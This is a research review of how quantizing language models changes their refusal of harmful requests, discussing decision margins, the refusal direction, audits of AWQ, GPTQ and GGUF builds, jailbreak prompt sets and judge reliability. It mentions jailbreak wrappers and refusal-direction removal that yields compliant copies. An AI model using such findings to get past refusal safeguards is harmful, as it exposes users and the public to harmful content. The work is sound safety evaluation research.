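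Several teams have tested the margin account on decisions other than refusal, and the original model's margin predicted well which decisions changed. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. It rounded their weights and activations to 4 bits and recorded about 100,000 token choices from each on school mathematics problems. In a randomly chosen pair of one changed and one unchanged token, the changed one had the smaller original margin 98.7% of the time on LLaDA and 93.9% on Dream, compared with 50% by chance. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% changed on LLaDA and 51% on Dream, close to the half that a zero-mean error would produce. A normal curve with one fitted scale matched the observed flip rates to within an average of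 0.1 percentage points on LLaDA and 0.8 on Dream.

Confidence predicted flips almost as well in the decision models of *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. The smaller of the two, Clef-flash, gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for every flip in the Q8_0 build, 90% of the flips at Q4_K_M and 86% in a 4-bit floating-point build called NVFP4. No level of confidence ruled out a flip at 4 bits. Of the answers that the original gave with at least 90% confidence, the NVFP4 build changed 11 of 18,125 on Clef-flash and 28 of 19,233 on the 27-billion-weight model.

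Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed an alternative to the noise formula in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026), a study of sixteen models. They found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise to them, and that the effect differs between kinds of decision. Their relation between the original margin m and the build's margin m′ is roughly linear:

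m′ ≈ c × m + b

Here c is the shrinkage, below 1 if margins contract, and b is an offset that moves every margin equally. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, fitted this line to Laya, a 421-million-weight model that chooses among named options in one pass and writes no text. They found an offset but no shrinkage. The line fitted well for rounded weights, with an R² between 0.72 and 1.00, and predicted the share of flips on held-out items to within 1.1 percentage points. It did badly for other kinds of compression, such as deleting layers, with errors of up to 9.0 points. Ranking the items by their original margin separated those that 4-bit rounding changed from the rest with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

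The test closest to refusal is in Razan and Shivam's *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (2026). They compared real 4-bit rounding with random weight noise that has no preferred direction, and looked at the margin of the first token in the reply. By Kaya's account, rounding caused more flips than the noise model predicted, and the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. The margin was therefore useful for identifying which refusals were at risk, but poor for estimating how many would be lost.

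With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost and gained refusals in nearly equal numbers. This is consistent with a zero-mean error, which would change close decisions about equally often in both directions. The safety system prompt prevented most of the lost refusals, presumably by widening the margin between refusing and complying.

A margin for refusal has to compare first tokens that lead to refusal with ones that lead to compliance. If the two likeliest first tokens are "I" and "Sorry", and both lead to a refusal, a tiny gap between them doesn't put the refusal at risk. General uncertainty about the first token also ignores this distinction, which may be why it had almost no correlation with refusal loss (0.08) in Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, a set of probes on quantized models. The sample was only 11 quantized builds, too few to detect anything but a strong relation.

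### A few directions among thousands

A model's activations at each layer are a list of thousands of numbers. A *direction* is a particular combination of those numbers, and the activations' *projection* is how far they extend along it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed that refusal depends largely on one direction, which they found by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Removing this direction from a model's weights produces a copy that seldom refuses, and Kaya used such copies to write the compliant openings.

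If refusal depends on so little of the activation space, an error that is small on average could still be large where refusal lies. Xu and colleagues put this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the energy of the activations divided by the energy of the rounding error. Let h be the activations, d the number of dimensions, and S the small set of dimensions that refusal uses. They define

α = (energy of h within S / size of S) / (total energy of h / d)

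so α is the energy per dimension in the refusal part relative to the average. If the rounding error spreads evenly over all dimensions, its energy per dimension is the same in both places and cancels, leaving

SNR in S = α × SNR overall

Suppose the activations have an average energy of 1 per dimension and the error has 0.01. The overall SNR is then 100, and a score that averages over everything would barely reflect the error. If the refusal dimensions hold a hundredth of the average energy (α = 0.01), the SNR there is 1, so the error is as strong as the signal. At α = 0.001, the error is ten times as strong as the signal.

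Xu and colleagues estimate this vulnerability at 100 to 1,000 times that of the full space and call it the root cause of the refusal losses. Their derivation shows only that an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the losses if the refusal directions carry that little energy, which doesn't follow from their having few dimensions. If refusal directions carried more than average energy, α would be above 1 and the same formula would make refusal more robust than the rest of the model. The formula also applies to a whole model, and it cannot explain why LLaMA-3.1-8B kept its refusals while its perplexity rose fivefold unless α differs between models.

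Xu and colleagues' second argument takes into account that rounding error does not spread evenly. Each entry in the activation list is a *channel* with its own range of values. When all the channels in a layer share one rounding step, the channel with the widest range sets the size of that step. If the widest channel spans 32 units, 4 bits divide that into 15 steps of about 2.1 units. A refusal channel that spans only 1 unit then rounds to one or two values and loses most of its information. With its own step size, it would have 15 steps of about 0.07 units.

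Xu and colleagues prove that separate quantization step sizes remove a share 1 − (mean R_S² / R²) of the squared error in the refusal channels, where R_S is the range of a refusal channel and R is the widest range in the layer. This share is 99.9% in the example, but it would be only 19% if each refusal channel's range were 90% of R.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on eleven models by quantizing the cache of a single layer to 3 bits, choosing the layer where this did the most harm. Giving each channel its own quantization step then removed between 50% and 100% of the refusal flips. That supports the view that a few wide channels damage refusal in others, though some of the percentages come from tiny counts. Gemma-2-9B's 100% refers to a flip rate of 5.4% on 63 prompts, or about three replies. None of the eleven models clearly had refusal in its widest channels, a case where separate steps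 should hardly help. They also found that the rounding error projected 8.2 times more strongly onto the refusal direction in a model where separate steps helped less than in one where they helped more.

However, there is evidence that quantization leaves the refusal direction almost unchanged. According to Kaya, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the direction before and after 8-bit and AWQ quantization and found a cosine similarity above 0.99. Chimeraforge reports values above 0.97. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and unrelated directions in a space this large score near 0.

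Both findings can be true, because the cosine between two directions does not measure a build's state on any one prompt. Each direction is a difference of averages over many prompts, so errors that vary from prompt to prompt mostly cancel. An error that lowers the projection by the same amount on harmful and harmless prompts cancels exactly. Quantization can therefore move the state on a particular harmful request a long way along a direction that has not turned. The experiments also differ, since Chhabra and Khalili quantized the weights while Xu and colleagues quantized the cache.

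A high cosine similarity rules out the explanation that rounding destroys the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but it does not measure how far each state moves. Kaya measured those movements and found them both in builds whose behaviour changed and in builds whose behaviour stayed the same, so a shifted projection did not reliably indicate lost refusals either.

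### Which way refusals move

Small errors matter in the opening tokens because refusal is concentrated there. This gives no reason to expect errors to cause more compliance than refusal, because the same shift of 0.3 nats in the other direction would raise the probability of refusal from 45% to 52.5%.

Zero-mean noise on the margins also favours neither refusal nor compliance, although most changes are still lost refusals when the original model refuses nearly everything. The noise formula cannot reverse more than half of any group of two-way choices, because Φ(−m/σ) approaches 50% but never exceeds it. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its AdvBench refusals with a 4-bit cache, and Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Losses above 90% probably need a systematic push toward compliance, or damage so severe that the output can no longer be described as a choice between two openers.

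Xu and colleagues attribute Gemma-2's sudden collapse to narrow refusal margins. In the noise model, narrow margins would have reduced refusals at 4 and 3 bits as well. The sudden collapse fits better with margins that are wide and similar in size, so that the noise exceeds many at the same bit width.

In the linear formula m′ ≈ c × m + b, the sign of b predicts the direction in which decisions flip. With c at 1 and b at −0.3, every refusal whose margin was under 0.3 nats becomes compliance, and no compliant reply becomes a refusal. A positive b does the opposite. Shrinkage alone changes no greedy decision, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. It does affect sampled replies. With c at 0.8, the probability of a refusing opener falls from 99% to 97.5%, and so does that of a complying opener. Neither c nor b is known before someone measures the build's margins,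 and Khan and Tiwari's results suggest that the values differ between kinds of model.

The signal-to-noise argument predicts a large error along the refusal direction, but not its sign. Whether the error pushes a model toward refusing or complying depends on the particular rounding. In Kaya's experiments, random errors of the same size as the real one changed refusal in both directions, with an average effect close to zero, while the real rounding error of each affected build had a consistent sign.

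Refusal counts can mislead when quantization garbles replies, because a judge may label the garbled text as refusal. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 18 refusals when only the keys were quantized, but only 8 when both keys and values were. Xu and colleagues examined 16 prompts on which only the keys-only version complied. Its replies were fluent, averaging 1,137 characters with a perplexity of 2.7 under the original model. When the values were quantized too, replies averaged 76 characters with a perplexity of 15.2, and the judge had counted this garbled text as refusal.

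## General quality scores against refusal in audits of quantized builds

Perplexity, KL divergence and token flip rates are all computed from a model's next-token predictions. Many teams instead judge a build by its finished answers, using benchmark accuracy or similarity to a reference answer. If those scores hold up, a team may postpone or skip the safety tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format, and concluded that good quality scores never justify skipping a refusal test. The conclusion is probably right, but some of the evidence is weaker than the headline numbers make it look.

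### The 51 combinations

Kadadekar used six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights: two sizes of Llama 3.2, two of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B, and Microsoft's Phi-2. Forty of the 51 builds are GGUF files, ranging from 16 bits down to Q2_K. The others are 4-bit builds, five AWQ and six GPTQ (the AWQ tool could not handle Phi-2's architecture). The baseline for each model is its 16-bit version, or Q8_0 for the two largest models, which leaves 45 builds to compare with the six baselines.

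Every build answered 735 quality prompts covering summaries, question answering, code, creative writing, classification and two multiple-choice benchmarks. Kadadekar scored the written answers with three capability metrics. BERTScore compares an answer with a reference using another network's numerical representations of words, so a good paraphrase can score well. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Coherence is a similarity score computed on whole sentences. The audit included neither perplexity nor KL divergence.

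The safety set had 468 prompts. Refusal rates come from 220 of them: 100 AdvBench requests and 120 "jailbreak" prompts, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past a refusal. The other 248 test truthfulness and social bias. A search for about 15 phrase patterns labelled the replies, and so did a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of the replies, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them.

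### The hidden-danger rule

Kadadekar calls a build a *hidden danger* if its quality score is no more than 2 points below the baseline while its refusal rate is at least 10 points below. A near-hidden danger may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine builds met the stricter rule and one met the looser one. The table combines Kadadekar's list with the judge's figures from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer, non-peer-reviewed report from Kadadekar's research programme. All changes are in percentage points.

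| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, listed | Refusal, by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
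| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K (near) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are in the "hidden danger" category. The other four, all Qwen models, are not, although their refusal rates fell by 14 to 48 points. The two Qwen2.5-1.5B builds are excluded because their BERTScore also fell by 13 to 14 points, so a quality check would have caught them.

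The GGUF builds from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M look much safer. None is on the list, and their refusal rates, as scored by the judge, never changed by more than 2.7 points. However, the Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B meets the rule as written. It lost 22 of 220 refusals by phrase search, exactly 10 points, while its BERTScore fell by 0.9. Omitting it does no harm, because the judge recorded 100% refusal for both the build and its baseline, but the omission shows how much the list depends on how refusals are counted.

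### Phrase search and judge

The refusal losses on Kadadekar's list match the phrase-search figures in the technical report. For the three GGUF builds, the judge's labels give losses of only 3.6 to 8.4 points, below the 10-point cut-off. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category when Claude replaced Gemma as the judge. But Gemma's labels already contradict the categories of those three builds, so those categories cannot depend on the judge, and replacing the judge does not test them.

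For Mistral-7B at Q8_0, the phrase search found refusals on 23.6% of harmful prompts and the judge found them on 91.3%, because Mistral often declines in words the search patterns don't include. The losses listed for its AWQ and GPTQ builds therefore come from the phrase search, which missed most of the refusals.

The judge confirms large losses for five builds, all of models with 3.2 billion weights or fewer, but larger models are not necessarily safe. Kadadekar reports judged changes of up to 56.8 points among AWQ builds and 51.4 among GPTQ builds. Both exceed anything the technical report lists for the four smaller models, so they probably belong to Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, whose judged rates are blank in the report's tables. If so, the phrase search understated the loss in at least one 7-billion-weight model.

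### What the split signs show

Kadadekar's most general claim is that the relationship between quality and safety is not stable enough to use. For each of 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score, he correlated the two within each model, across that model's builds. In all 36, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

Random noise would give almost the same result. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All six would share a sign only 2 times in 64, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split between positive and negative. Splits would also be common if quality and refusal did rise and fall together. A handful of builds gives a noisy estimate, so suppose that each model has an 80% chance of showing the correct positive sign. All six would then be positive only 26% of the time,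 and 74% of pairings would still split.

Banterhearts reports mostly weak correlations between BERTScore and refusal for individual models, calculated before it added the 7-billion-weight AWQ and GPTQ builds. Each correlation is based on five to eight builds. With eight builds, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B exceeds that, at +0.94, because its quality and refusal fell together. The other five correlations range from −0.69 to +0.57.

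The pooled correlation between BERTScore and refusal depends heavily on the smallest model. It was +0.12 across all 41 builds, +0.49 without Llama-3.2-1B, and −0.20 without the Q2_K builds. Nobody has established a dependable relationship, which is enough to reject BERTScore as a proxy for refusal, but the splits don't show that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another. Kadadekar accepts much of this, calling the split signs a directional screen and basing the case against the proxy on the hidden-danger builds.

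### Why BERTScore rose while refusal collapsed

Quantization cut each weight to a quarter of its original bits in two builds of Llama-3.2-1B, yet BERTScore rose by more than 8 points and ROUGE-L doubled. Two Banterhearts reports explain these gains differently. According to the safety report, a model that stops refusing writes longer, more fluent harmful answers, which get higher text-quality scores. But the quality prompts are a separate set of ordinary tasks, so harmful answers don't enter the BERTScore average. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) calls the gains artifacts of degenerate output. In the GPTQ build, about 15% of four-word sequences were repeats, against 0.4% in the original model. But repetition doesn't obviously make a text more similar to its reference.

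The pattern across methods suggests another cause. The table shows changes from the 16-bit baseline in points, listing AWQ before GPTQ. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Model | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.3 / +8.5 | +25.8 / +27.3 | +1.5 / −7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.8 / 0.0 | +14.5 / +17.7 | −0.5 / −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −13.7 / −13.0 | −14.8 / −11.6 | +30.5 / +33.0 |
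| Phi-2 | – / +3.2 | – / +12.6 | – / +63.0 |

AWQ and GPTQ round weights differently, but within each model they changed the text scores by nearly the same amounts. The Q4_K_M builds of these models changed ROUGE-L by at most 3.4 points. Phi-2's ARC accuracy rose from 8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 71% after quantization. Rounding weights cannot add scientific knowledge, so the baseline answers must have been in a format the scoring script could not parse.

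The two groups differed in software as well as rounding. The GGUF files ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. The baselines come from the GGUF side, so a comparison of an AWQ build with its baseline includes a change of software.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) compared Ollama with two other servers, vLLM and Hugging Face's TGI, on the same prompts. Llama-3.2-1B refused 88% to 95% of AdvBench requests as a Q4_K_M or Q8_0 file in Ollama, but only 54% as an unquantized 16-bit model in the other two. On jailbreak prompts, it refused 92.5% to 98.3% in Ollama and 50% in the others. At those rates, the 16-bit model would have refused about 52% of the audit's 220 prompts. The audit's baseline for this model is 93.6%, and its AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 31.8% and 25.5%. A change of server without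 any quantization could therefore account for about 42 points of the AWQ build's 62-point drop and the GPTQ build's 68-point drop.

The report lists the chat template, the markers that a program puts around the user's message, as a suspected but unproven cause, because GGUF files carry their own copy and the other servers read theirs from a different file. A model that receives prompts without the expected markers might refuse less and write in a different style, which would fit the odd quality scores. In Banterhearts' *Deployment safety notice*, the model card for the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the example code passes a question to the model without the markers that the card lists. That code is not the audit's script, and the safety report states that all formats received the same prompt templates.

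Software cannot be the whole explanation either. For the 3-billion-weight Llama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap between Ollama and the other servers was only 3 to 7 points on the overall safety score. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B ran in the same software but refused 59.5% and 36.4% of harmful prompts, so that difference must come from the builds. Running each 16-bit original in Transformers on the same prompts would be a simple way to supply the missing control. Banterhearts acknowledges that the study does not separate format from software, but Kadadekar's paper does not list this among its limitations.

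### Could the files be defective?

Kadadekar made all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds himself with default settings and did not compare them with other publishers' builds of the same models. A mistake in making them could have damaged refusal in ways that a careful 4-bit build would avoid. The quality report lists AutoGPTQ 0.7.1 as the tool and WikiText-2 as the calibration text, but the model card for one of the same checkpoints lists GPTQModel 5.8.0 and C4, a large collection of web pages, so at least one description of that checkpoint is wrong.

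Defects or a software mismatch would undermine the safety report's advice never to deploy AWQ or GPTQ where safety matters. They would weaken Kadadekar's main claim much less, because a team that received a faulty file, or served a good one with the wrong template, would want its quality score to reveal the problem, and BERTScore did not.

### A score that rises too much

Several of the failures occur because the rule treats any rise in quality as good. A team could instead investigate any change of more than 2 points in either direction. That would flag both 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B, the GPTQ build of Phi-2 and the Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-7B. Applying the same limit to ROUGE-L would add both 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B. BERTScore and ROUGE-L together would then miss at most three of the nine hidden dangers: the two Mistral builds and the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B, where the judge measured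 a loss of only 3.6 points.

A limit this tight also rejects good builds. The Q4_K_M build of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 2.6 points of BERTScore, but its judged refusal rate fell by only 1.3 points. The audit shows that a capability metric can miss a large loss of refusal, but it leaves open whether KL divergence would have missed it too. A build whose ROUGE-L has doubled writes very different text from its original, so its KL divergence would probably have been high.

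### Probes inside the models

Kadadekar also looked for an internal sign of danger, using four probes on 17 copies (the six 16-bit models and the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds). Neither the uncertainty of the first token nor the angle of the refusal direction separated dangerous builds from the rest. Chimeraforge reports the same null results from an equally small sample. Changes in the models' confidence were no more useful, with correlations below 0.09 in absolute value.

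In the fourth probe, Kadadekar took the 5% of neurons in each layer whose responses to harmful and harmless prompts differed most, and found that their quantization error was 1.39 times that of the other neurons. The difference was very unlikely to be chance, but it was just as large in builds that kept their refusals (p = 0.98). It might help explain how rounding disturbs refusal, but it cannot identify the builds in which refusal fails. A screen based on how the refusals begin did better on the same builds, and a later section covers it along with other measures more directly related to refusal.

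### Audits with other models and settings

Kadadekar's results come from models with up to 7.6 billion weights, answering single English prompts at temperature 0. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested whether quantization and random sampling make each other's effects worse. They ran nine instruct models from six families at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1, for 161 configurations in all.

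Concern that compression damages models unevenly predates these studies. Hong, Duan and colleagues audited the trustworthiness of compressed models in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), and Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined 66 quantized variants in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (2025). Kadadekar cites both as evidence that trust-related behaviour can change while general usefulness stays acceptable. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), Agnihotri, Xu and Vath cite Hong and colleagues for the finding that compression affects some behaviours more than others, and report similar unevenness in two small Qwen3 models.

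### Qwen3 at 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights

Agnihotri and colleagues compared the 16-bit Qwen3-4B with an 8-bit build, an AWQ build and a plain 4-bit build (INT4). Each version answered 300 prompts from each of four sets, with five worked examples before every prompt, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the replies. InFoBench, a set of precise instructions, and WildChat, a set of real users' often vague requests, measure general ability. DeceptionBench records how often the model goes along with requests for deception, and SORRY-Bench does the same for harmful content.

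| Qwen3-4B | InFoBench success | WildChat success | Deceptive requests followed | Harmful requests followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| 8-bit | 80.3% | 62.7% | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 62.3% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| INT4 | 82.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

At INT4 the model's instruction-following score fell by only 1 point, while its compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11. With 300 prompts, the standard error of that rise is about 4 points, so it is probably real. The 4.3-point rise on SORRY-Bench is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. When SORRY-Bench's own judge scored responses to 426 of the benchmark's prompts, the rise was larger, at 8.2 points, and compliance was much higher overall, at 35.9% for the original and 44.1% for INT4.

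Whether a quality check would have warned of the drop in refusals depends on the benchmark. On InFoBench, INT4 scores best of the three builds and AWQ worst, the reverse of their order on harmful requests, where AWQ refused slightly more than the original. On WildChat, INT4 scores worst, with a loss of 8.3 points, which would have given a warning. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that rounding harms responses to vague or morally ambiguous prompts more than responses to explicit ones. That would explain why WildChat and DeceptionBench scores moved most, but four sets of 300 prompts on one model are weak evidence for a general rule. Multiple-choice scores changed by at most about 5 points at INT4, and those on ethics and bias fell by about as much as those on knowledge.

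AWQ did little harm here, whereas refusal rates measured by phrase search fell by 14 to 62 points in Kadadekar's AWQ builds. The two results don't directly contradict each other because the models differ, but they are evidence against treating AWQ as unsafe in general.

The 1.7-billion-weight model broke down at INT4. Its success rate on programming problems fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, although its multiple-choice scores again changed by only about 5 points. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6% of 450 prompts, but this may overstate the loss of refusal because many more replies were incoherent. Agnihotri and colleagues marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats, and the share of such replies rose from 3.1% to 42%.

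Those figures limit how much usable harmful content the build could have added. The judge counted 349 of the INT4 replies as compliant, but only 261 INT4 replies passed the repetition check, so at least 88 of the compliant replies were incoherent. The original had 255 compliant replies and 14 incoherent ones, so at least 241 were both compliant and coherent. For INT4 that number is at most 261. Coherent compliance therefore rose by at most 20 replies, or 4.4 points of the 21-point increase in judged compliance.

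## Likelihood and refusal when the rounding error has a fixed size

A change in refusal has several possible causes when an audit compares builds from different tools, file formats and models. In November 2026 Kaya narrowed them down by making most builds of three chat models with one tool, from the same 16-bit files, and measuring likelihood and compliance on each. Kaya also made artificial builds whose weight errors were as large as the real rounding error but had a different pattern. If distance from the original determined how often a model refuses, builds with equally large errors should refuse about equally often.

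### Three models in two settings

The models are Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In the *forced start*, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and had the model continue. In the *free start*, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. Kaya had set these prompts aside and used 200 others for exploration.

The original and the build both responded to every prompt under greedy decoding, and a judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled the replies. Kaya counted a reply as compliant if it did all or part of what the request asked. In this section, a *shift* is the build's compliance rate minus the original's, so it has the opposite sign to the net shift defined earlier, which is based on the refusal rate. To test a shift, Kaya took only the prompts whose label changed and checked whether the split between the two directions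 was consistent with fair coin tosses.

The likelihood score is the rise in negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Kaya computed the probability that each build assigned to those replies. If the replies were sampled from the original, the expected rise would equal the KL divergence. With greedy decoding, they contain only the original's top-ranked tokens, so a build that gives those tokens lower probability scores worse, even if it still ranks them first. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 and the build gives them 0.80 and 0.20, the NLL of the first token rises by 0.118 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.037.

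### Loss and shift, format by format

Kaya's default build rounds weights to 4 bits in groups of 64. The mixed build keeps some weight matrices at 6 bits. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. The table lists each model's builds in order of likelihood loss.

| Model and setting | Format | Bits per weight | NLL rise (nats) | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 |
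| | AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| | 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| | Mixed 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| | 4-bit default | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| | MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| | AWQ | 4.50 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| | 4-bit default | 4.50 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| | GPTQ | 4.50 | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| | MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
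| Qwen3-4B, forced start | 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.002 | −1.2 |
| | 4-bit default | 4.50 | 0.138 | −1.6 |
| | MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.221 | −0.4 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MXFP4 build lost the most likelihood but did not shift in compliance, while four builds that lost less became 4 to 8 points more compliant. Over all six builds, the rank correlation between likelihood loss and the shift in compliance is 0.03. Without MXFP4 it is 0.8, but five builds are too few to distinguish even that from chance. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build failed to stop and wrote an invented next message from the user. Its large likelihood loss may partly reflect faults like this one, which are unrelated to refusal.

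In Llama-3.2-3B, larger likelihood losses mostly went with larger drops in compliance, again with a rank correlation of 0.8. The exception is AWQ, which lost nearly as much likelihood as the default build (0.032 against 0.038) but had a compliance rate 11 points higher.

A cut-off also fails to separate the builds that shifted from those that did not. A cut-off of 0.05 nats would reject every 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B and both of those listed for Qwen3-4B, although three of these builds did not shift. But it would pass the default and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, which did shift. A cut-off of 0.01 would catch every shift in the table, but it would also reject every 4-bit build. Likelihood was reliable for detecting a broken build. The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 nats per token, so Kaya dropped it from the study.

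### What changes at 8 bits

Kaya used the 8-bit builds to measure how often labels change when the model has barely changed. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text for all 100 replies checked in each of two models, so the software added no noise. The 8-bit builds barely changed the likelihood, but only 8% of forced-start replies from Qwen2.5-3B, 35% from Llama-3.2-3B and 7% from Qwen3-4B matched the original's token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, respectively. None of the three compliance rates changed by more than 1.2 points, which is within chance.

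At 4 bits this churn roughly doubled, but it was still a poor guide to the change in refusal rate. The default build of Llama-3.2-3B changed 104 of 562 forced-start labels, 52 in each direction, so the rate did not change. Random sampling causes as much churn without quantization. When Kaya sampled the original models twice, the labels differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and the decision to refuse changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts.

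Restarting a server can produce flips. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, two identically configured servers running the same NVFP4 build disagreed on 20 of 2,400 decisions for the smaller model and 22 for the larger, nearly as many as rounding to Q8_0 changed.

An 8-bit build is not always a safe baseline. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, using LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that rounds the activations as well as the weights. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate on the 520 AdvBench prompts was about 10 percentage points higher at 8 bits than at 16 bits. Individual labels also depended on which prompts the software processed together, and shuffling the order changed 35 labels at 8 bits and one at 16 bits. Refusals rose in both orders,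 so the increase was not batch noise. Kaya's advice to use 8 bits where memory allows is based on builds that round only the weights.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The judge missed a lot of harmful content in the forced start. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which build had written which, covering every pair on which the judge's two labels differed and a random sample of the rest. When weighted to represent all 562 prompts, Kaya's labels marked 38.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 21.1% for the judge's. Kaya capped replies at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached the cap. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it.

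For Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build, the estimated shift was +6.2 points with the judge's labels, +11.0 with those of a second automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, and +19.4 with human labels. All three estimates have the same sign, but the largest is about three times the smallest. The human estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 6 to 33 points, because each pair from the largest sampled group represents about 16 prompts. The study's author did all the labelling alone, with both replies to a prompt side by side, and nobody checked the labels.

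Llama-3.2-3B's drop in the free start was not checked against human labels. The judge recorded 54 prompts on which only the original complied and 13 on which only the 4-bit build did. Llama Guard's labels also show a drop, of 7.2 points. The judge undercounted harm where Kaya could check it, so the true size of the drop is uncertain too. But labeling errors could create the drop only if they affected the two builds differently.

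### More refusals, including of harmless requests

A drop in compliance with jailbreaks could mean that rounding made Llama-3.2-3B better at recognising harm. Kaya tested this on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and on 210 harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The table gives the change in compliance, in points, for each model's default 4-bit build, and includes SORRY-Bench as another set of harmful prompts.

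| Prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Harmful, jailbreaks, free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| Harmful, SORRY-Bench | +3.2 | −5.0 | +3.8 |
| Safe, XSTest | +6.4 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Safe, worded like jailbreaks | +1.0 | −5.7 | +8.6 |

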